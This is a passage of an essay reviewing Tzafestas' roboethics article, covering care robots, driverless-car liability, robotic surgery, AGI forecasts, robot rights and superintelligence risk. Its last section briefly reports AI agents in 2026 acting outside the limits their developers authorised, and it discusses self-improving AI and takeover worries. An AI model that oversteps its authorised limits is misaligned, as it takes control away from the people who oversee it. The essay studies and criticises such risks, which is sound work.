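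At least one large controlled study has tested for benefits. Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) studied the robot seal Paro with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Over ten weeks, one group had three 15-minute sessions a week with Paro, a second had the same sessions with its robotic functions switched off, and a third had only their usual care. People talked to the working robot and looked at it more than the switched-off one, but it was otherwise no better. Video recordings also showed somewhat more pleasure and less agitation with the working robot than under usual care, but a standard questionnaire on agitation found no difference between the groups.

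This matters for the argument about deception. If a soft toy gives much of the same comfort as a robot, a care home can avoid most of the imitation by using one, although some residents may think the toy is alive too.

The trial also complicates Tzafestas' rule that robots should add to human care and never replace it. Staff did not guide the residents during their 15-minute sessions. If the residents would otherwise have been alone, the robot added to their care, but it would become a replacement if the home then cut a nurse's visit because they seemed content. Since this depends on staffing decisions and not on the robot, the rule is really for managers and whoever sets their budgets.

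Tzafestas did not foresee that people could lose a robot they were attached to because its maker went out of business. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding round fell through. It made Moxie, a talking robot for children that cost about $800 and depended on the company's servers. Parents had to explain to their children that Moxie would soon stop talking, and some posted videos of the children crying. Embodied later released software that lets technically skilled owners run the robot without those servers. A bankruptcy can take away every robot of its kind at once, and makers could reduce this harm by preparing such software before they sell the first robot.

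### Cars without drivers

According to Tzafestas, most carmakers in 2018 were at level 1 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). A level 1 car helps with either steering or speed. Google expected to release a fully driverless car by 2020.

That forecast came true in a limited form. Google's project, by then the company Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 and later expanded to other American cities. Its cars are at level 4, which means they need no driver but operate only in certain areas and conditions.

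Waymo's driverless cars also seem to be safer than human drivers in the cities where they operate. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared crashes over 56.7 million miles of driverless trips with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The Waymo cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse. Most of the researchers work for Waymo. Serious crashes are also rare enough that the 85% is uncertain, with a plausible range from 39% to 99%, though even 39% would be a large improvement.

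Tzafestas asks who will be liable when a driverless car crashes, whether the manufacturer, the makers of the hardware or software, or even another car that sent a faulty signal. He does not mention that a self-driving Uber test car had already killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The employee who was supposed to watch the road was streaming a television show. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. When someone sits behind the wheel, that person is the obvious one to blame under the law, even if people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works.

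When a car with no one in it crashes, the company that runs it is the obvious one to blame, but others may share the blame. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver struck and injured a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but its software then made her injuries worse by trying to pull over, which dragged her about six metres.

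Legislators have begun to answer Tzafestas' question. Under a British law passed a month after his article, the insurer pays the victim of a self-driving car first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim does not have to work out which component failed. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 makes a company responsible for how an authorised self-driving car drives, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for it. In California, a law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send notices of traffic violations to the manufacturer when there is no driver to ticket.

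The British arrangement seems better than making an injured pedestrian sue several suppliers, because the manufacturer is the only party that can correct the software in every car. Heavy liability might delay a technology that prevents injuries, but the manufacturer should have fewer claims to pay if its cars crash less often.

### Surgery, assistive devices and cyborgs

Tzafestas applies six principles of medical ethics to medical robots. Patients may accept or refuse treatment, doctors should act in their interest and avoid harming them, scarce resources should be distributed justly, and patients have a right to the truth and to dignity. His main question about robotic surgery concerns justice. He asks whether it is ethical to make patients or the health system pay for the robot if its benefit is marginal.

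The benefit of robotic surgery depends on the operation. James Catto and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 338 British patients with bladder cancer to robot-assisted or open removal of the bladder. In the first 90 days, the robot group spent a median of 82 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 80 for the open-surgery group. Wound complications affected 5.6% of the robot group and 16% of the open-surgery group, and blood clots affected 1.9% and 8.3%. A later economic analysis of the trial put the extra cost at about £1,100 per patient, or roughly £100,000 for each additional year of healthy life, several times what the National Health Service normally pays. The robot group was better off, but the same money would probably have done more good elsewhere, a conflict between beneficence and justice that the six principles do not resolve.

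For assistive devices such as wheelchairs and artificial limbs, Tzafestas gives a four-level decision scheme:

1. The professional and the client choose the right device.
2. Competent therapists work together on the therapy.
3. The institution makes sure that devices are effective, reliable and worth their cost.
4. Society provides the resources and the legislation.

This scheme is useful for seeing who has to act, since a good therapist can't make up for a missing budget, but it is less useful for making the decision. Much the same principles appear at several levels, with little guidance on how to resolve conflicts between them. His most practical advice, which is separate from the scheme, is that a device should not do what the person can still do unaided, because that will probably make the disability worse. For example, a powered wheelchair may be the safest choice for someone who can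 still walk a little, but it may also cause her to stop walking.

Tzafestas defines cyborgs broadly enough to include anyone with a pacemaker or an artificial hip, though one disadvantage he lists, the cost of replacing "damaged armor plating", would apply to few of these people. Following the engineer Kevin Warwick, he argues that the greatest ethical concern is linking human and machine mental functioning in a way that changes the person's nature, not repairing or enhancing the body.

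This concern is partly justified, because a brain implant, unlike a new arm, might change its owner's values. But medicine already uses implants that can affect the mind. Tzafestas lists brain implants for Parkinson's disease among the advantages of cyborg technology, and doctors have reported that this kind of stimulation makes some patients impulsive or changes their mood. Many patients accept the risk because the disease is worse. Implants that don't affect the mind can also cause serious problems by making people dependent on the manufacturer. The American company Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants around 2020, leaving more than 350 people with obsolete electronics in their eyes and no assurance of repairs.

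## Human-level robots, robot rights and the fear of superintelligence

After the six areas of application, Tzafestas turns to robots that did not yet exist. The robots of 2018 had "artificial narrow intelligence", meaning they could do specific tasks, sometimes better than people, but could not take on new ones. By 2040, he writes, robots "are expected to" have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to mean that they will compete with humans in all activities and perhaps pass for human. He expects intelligence beyond ours to follow soon after.

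Tzafestas does not say who expects this, and he gives no citation for the date. Two sentences later he mentions Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, but credits him only with predicting that machines will have consciousness, emotions and a conscience.

The date does match Moravec's timetable. In *Robot* (1998), which Tzafestas cites, Moravec expected four generations of general-purpose robots about ten years apart, with the brainpower of a lizard in 2010, a mouse in 2020, a monkey in 2030 and a human in 2040. He derived these dates by estimating that matching a human brain takes about 100 trillion computer instructions per second, then projecting when a robot could carry a computer that fast. Chips of roughly that speed were on sale by the early 2020s, but no robot had human abilities, so human-level robots evidently require more than fast hardware.

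Tzafestas may also have been thinking of the expert survey that Müller and Bostrom conducted in 2012 and 2013 and report in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). The median respondent gave even odds that machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person by 2040 to 2050. Tzafestas' "expected" is stronger than even odds, and his "soon after" is bolder than the experts' estimate of up to 30 years for the further step to superintelligence.

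### Forecasts in 2026

Forecasters still disagree by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance overall by 2039, which makes Tzafestas look optimistic. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

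People who build AI expect it much sooner. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*. On 25 November 2026, his co-founder Shane Legg provisionally estimated a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

Part of the gap comes from different definitions of AGI. Legg's minimal AGI has to do the kinds of thinking that people can typically do, while the panel's has to beat nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the tasks of every desk job and cost at most five times as much as they do.

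The forecasters' recent records also differ. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it too. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted for six months ahead tended to take six to 18 months. Stretching Hassabis' forecast by the same factor puts AGI between 2028 and 2035. This calculation is crude, because errors over six months may not carry over to years, but even the later date is before 2040.

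### Robots lag behind

The panel's definition excludes physical work, and Hassabis and Legg are talking about thinking, so none of this is about robots. Tzafestas connects it to robots by assuming that their intelligence follows the development of AI.

Moravec is awkward to cite in support of this assumption, because he is best known for observing, in *Mind Children* (1988), that it is easier to make a computer match an adult on an intelligence test than match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving.

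The gap he described was still wide in early 2026. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed robot abilities task by task. Robots that mainly need to move around, such as delivery robots, were in commercial use, but most tasks that involve handling objects were still limited to the lab. The main obstacle was getting robots to work in new settings. For example, one robot could turn a key in a lock, but its makers had not shown that it could open any other door. Robots were also typically three to ten times slower than people, although speed matters less for tasks they can do while the owner is out, such as folding laundry.

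Progress since then has been fast. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, tested its machines on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to them. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour.

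Language models have contributed to the acceleration. In the ranking behind Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Tzafestas was right to the extent that improving a language model can now improve a robot.

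The skills are very uneven, though. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It always succeeded at playing a melody on a toy piano and adding numbers on an abacus, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

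Cost is a further obstacle. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but they can compete with human labour on price for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Present-day robots can do little of a nurse's job, even under highly controlled conditions. AGI in software now looks likely to arrive before 2040, but a robot that could work a nurse's shift at a price a nursing home would pay may take longer.

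### Is creativity the difference?

Tzafestas reports that "several robotics scientists", whom he does not name, think creativity would still separate humans from robots that could reason, feel and act morally.

Recent results in mathematics make this answer hard to defend. In early November 2026, a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory, on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The theorem means that for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't manage with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary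 four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). A human who constructed these spaces would certainly get credit for creativity.

One can object that people posed these problems, and that asking a new question takes more imagination than answering an old one. Hassabis has proposed a test of such imagination, which Kanchwala calls the Einstein Test. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This is a good test of a rare ability, but nearly every human would fail it too, so it can't distinguish humans from robots.

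The unnamed scientists also seem to have had the order wrong when they imagined that robots would be self-aware, emotional and moral before they were creative. The AI systems of 2026 produce original mathematics, but nobody has shown that they feel anything.

### Three opinions on robot rights

How people should treat robots depends more on whether robots can feel than on whether they can be creative. Tzafestas writes that today's robots may not deserve rights, but many thinkers expect future ones to have some, such as payment for their services, a vote, or the protection humans enjoy. He quotes three opinions from the website of the Scuola di Robotica, the Italian robotics school that Veruggio founded.

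Ray Jarvis, a roboticist at Monash University in Australia, thought that people would naturally empathise with a self-aware machine. If it could feel pain, or knew that it was a slave, we would want to give it rights, though he was unsure how far to go. He was probably right about how people would react. But our empathy is poor evidence that a machine can suffer, because people also empathise with toys, and the nursing-home residents who chatted to a robot seal were not responding to anything it felt.

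Simon Longstaff, of the St James Ethics Centre, replied that it depends on what makes someone a person. Some philosophers say a person must have preferences, which would exclude a severely disabled baby and include some animals. He suggested altruism instead. A hungry lion does not spare a gazelle that has young to feed, whereas humans can overcome their instincts, and he doubted that anyone could program a machine to do the same.

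Altruism is the wrong criterion here. It might be a reason to call a robot a moral agent, but the question was whether a robot is a moral patient. Babies aren't altruistic either, and nobody concludes that we may treat them as we like. Whether a robot could meet the criterion also depends on what altruism means. Bryson (2016), in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, discusses yeast cells that use up resources to make digestive enzymes from which their neighbours benefit. By a common definition in biology this is altruism, and a programmer could easily copy it. Longstaff presumably meant resisting temptation, which a robot can't do unless someone first gives it temptations.

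Jo Bell, of the group Animal Liberation, argued that societies have gradually come to include other races, women and disabled people among those who can think and feel, so if there were machines that could too, we would have to extend some rights to them. This argument depends mostly on whether robots can think and feel, which is in doubt. The people in Bell's examples always could, even though others refused to admit it.

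### Bryson's reply

Jarvis, Longstaff and Bell all assume that a robot's moral status depends on what the robot is like. Bryson argues that this leaves out our choice of what to build. Animals exist whether or not we have decided how to treat them, but we design robots, so we can meet our obligations by changing the robot as well as how we treat it.

Bryson then asks who would benefit if we built robots that deserved moral consideration. She answers that people would gain little except flattery, and some would waste money their children or parents needed on a robot, or blame a robot for deaths that were a politician's fault. The robot would not benefit from being able to suffer, and not building it would not harm it, unless unbuilt robots have rights. She concludes that we are obliged not to build AI to which we would have obligations.

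This conclusion is compatible with what Jarvis said, because he was considering what we should do if a machine suffers, and Bryson wants to make sure that none ever does. Bell's examples don't refute her view either. A society that chose to deny women rights was still wrong, but no one had designed those women, so no one could have met their obligations to them by designing them differently.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that designers know how to leave suffering out. Bryson was confident in 2016 that they did, because many AI systems already existed and none of them suffered. This is easy to accept for a chess program but less obvious for a model that learned from an enormous amount of human writing, since nobody specified in detail what happens inside it. Her advice may still be right, but developers can't reliably follow it if they can't tell which systems suffer.

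The American public leans towards Bryson's view. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), report that 38% of US adults in 2023 supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69% supported banning sentient AI. One in five believed that some AI was already sentient. In 2024 Utah passed a law that forbids public bodies to grant AI legal personhood. It makes no exception for a machine that can feel, so Utah has in effect decided against personhood without waiting to learn whether any machine can.

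### Companions that do not care

The American roboticist Ron Arkin worried about people rather than robots. Tzafestas cites a warning from the American Psychological Association that loneliness may become a more serious public health hazard than obesity. Arkin suggested companion robots as one solution, but wanted a close study of the ethics of bonding with them. He said robots spread an illusion of life and can make us believe they care about us, when what they care about "is nothing".

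If that is true, someone can still wrong the lonely person who loves the robot, even though nobody can wrong the robot itself. Tzafestas asks whether a robot needs real feelings before people can respect it as a partner. The answer depends on what kind of partner he means. Two people can carry a sofa downstairs together without caring about each other, and a robot could take one end. But friends do need to care about each other, so Arkin's illusion is harmful in a friendship, even if it briefly comforts someone.

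The larger danger is that people with such companions will make less effort with other people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 68% of experts and 67% of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, compared with 51% of superforecasters. These are opinions about AI in general, and the trials of companion robots so far have been too short to test them.

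### Good's argument and Bryson's list

Tzafestas writes that many AI thinkers have feared that intelligent machines could threaten humanity, and gives one example, the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good argued that a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity could design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

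Good was more hopeful than this suggests. He opened his paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Tzafestas omits that condition, the part of the argument most relevant to ethics.

The argument has a gap, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and even a brilliant designer has to wait for experiments and new chips. But the process Good described is no longer purely hypothetical. AI is speeding up research, which could create a runaway loop, according to Croxton (2026) in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, and some experts think superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers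 surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

Tzafestas follows Good with Bryson's reasons not to worry, which he again credits to Roger Moore:

- AI raises the same kinds of problem as other artefacts.
- Nobody should take advantage of people's ignorance to pass AI off as human.
- No robot will ever be your friend.

Only the first of these addresses Good's argument. The other two are sound advice about honesty and affection, but a machine can be dangerous without being anyone's friend. Bryson supported the first with the example of calculators, which are better than us at arithmetic but have not taken over the world. But a calculator does not design other calculators, and it does nothing until someone presses a key.

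Bryson also named two things to worry about. One is human culture, which she compared to a superintelligence that is converting the planet into "apes, cows, and paper clips". The paper clips come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that pursues the harmless goal of making paper clips so thoroughly that it converts the planet into them. Bryson's point is that culture already does something similar, because people and livestock are replacing most large wild animals without anyone having planned it.

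This is a good reason to worry about culture, but it weakens Bryson's reassurance about AI. If a process without intentions can remake the planet, an AI could do so without wanting power. Part of her complaint was that fear of superintelligence treated a present problem as if it were 30 to 60 years away. That point is much weaker now that some forecasts put superintelligence two or three years away.

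She also worries about prediction, because as models of human behaviour improve, they need less data about a person to predict what that person will do. Someone who carefully guards their own data may still be predictable from other people's data.

Tzafestas takes both sides without noticing the conflict. Early in the article he says that the dangers of robots do not differ from those of factories or weapons, but near the end he asks what the "existential" risks of superintelligent robots are. He could reconcile the two by limiting the first statement to the robots of 2018, but he does not. He also asks whether it is ethical to hand over all our difficult decisions, or all our autonomy, to machines that decide well. This danger differs from Good's, because people could give up control for convenience even if no machine ever disobeyed them.

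### Four tasks for the future

Tzafestas ends his discussion of the future with four tasks for roboethics, each described in a single line: making sure that humans can control future robots, preventing their illegal use, protecting the data they collect, and making them traceable and identifiable.

Many of the uses people fear most are legal, so preventing illegal use would not stop them. These include autonomous weapons in countries that have accepted no ban on them. Data protection has a similar limit if Bryson is right about prediction. Every recording a care robot made of its patient could stay secret, and the robot's maker could still use what it had learned from other patients to predict when she would give in. The law would have to restrict what companies infer and do, as well as what they store.

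Traceability is the easiest of the four to achieve, for instance through the register that Boden and her colleagues suggested. A court can use a register to find out whom to ask about an accident, but a register prevents accidents only by making owners more careful.

Human control is the hardest problem, and Tzafestas was wrong to leave it for the future. During 2026, AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had authorised, both in tests and on real computer systems. They did this without being superintelligent or having bodies. Language models now also control some of the best robots, so a robot may have the same fault and be able to act on it physically. Written rules and training reduce the risk, but an engineer should not rely on the robot's software to enforce its own limits. For example, if a care robot must never give a patient a second dose, the medicine drawer should have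 a lock that only a nurse can open.
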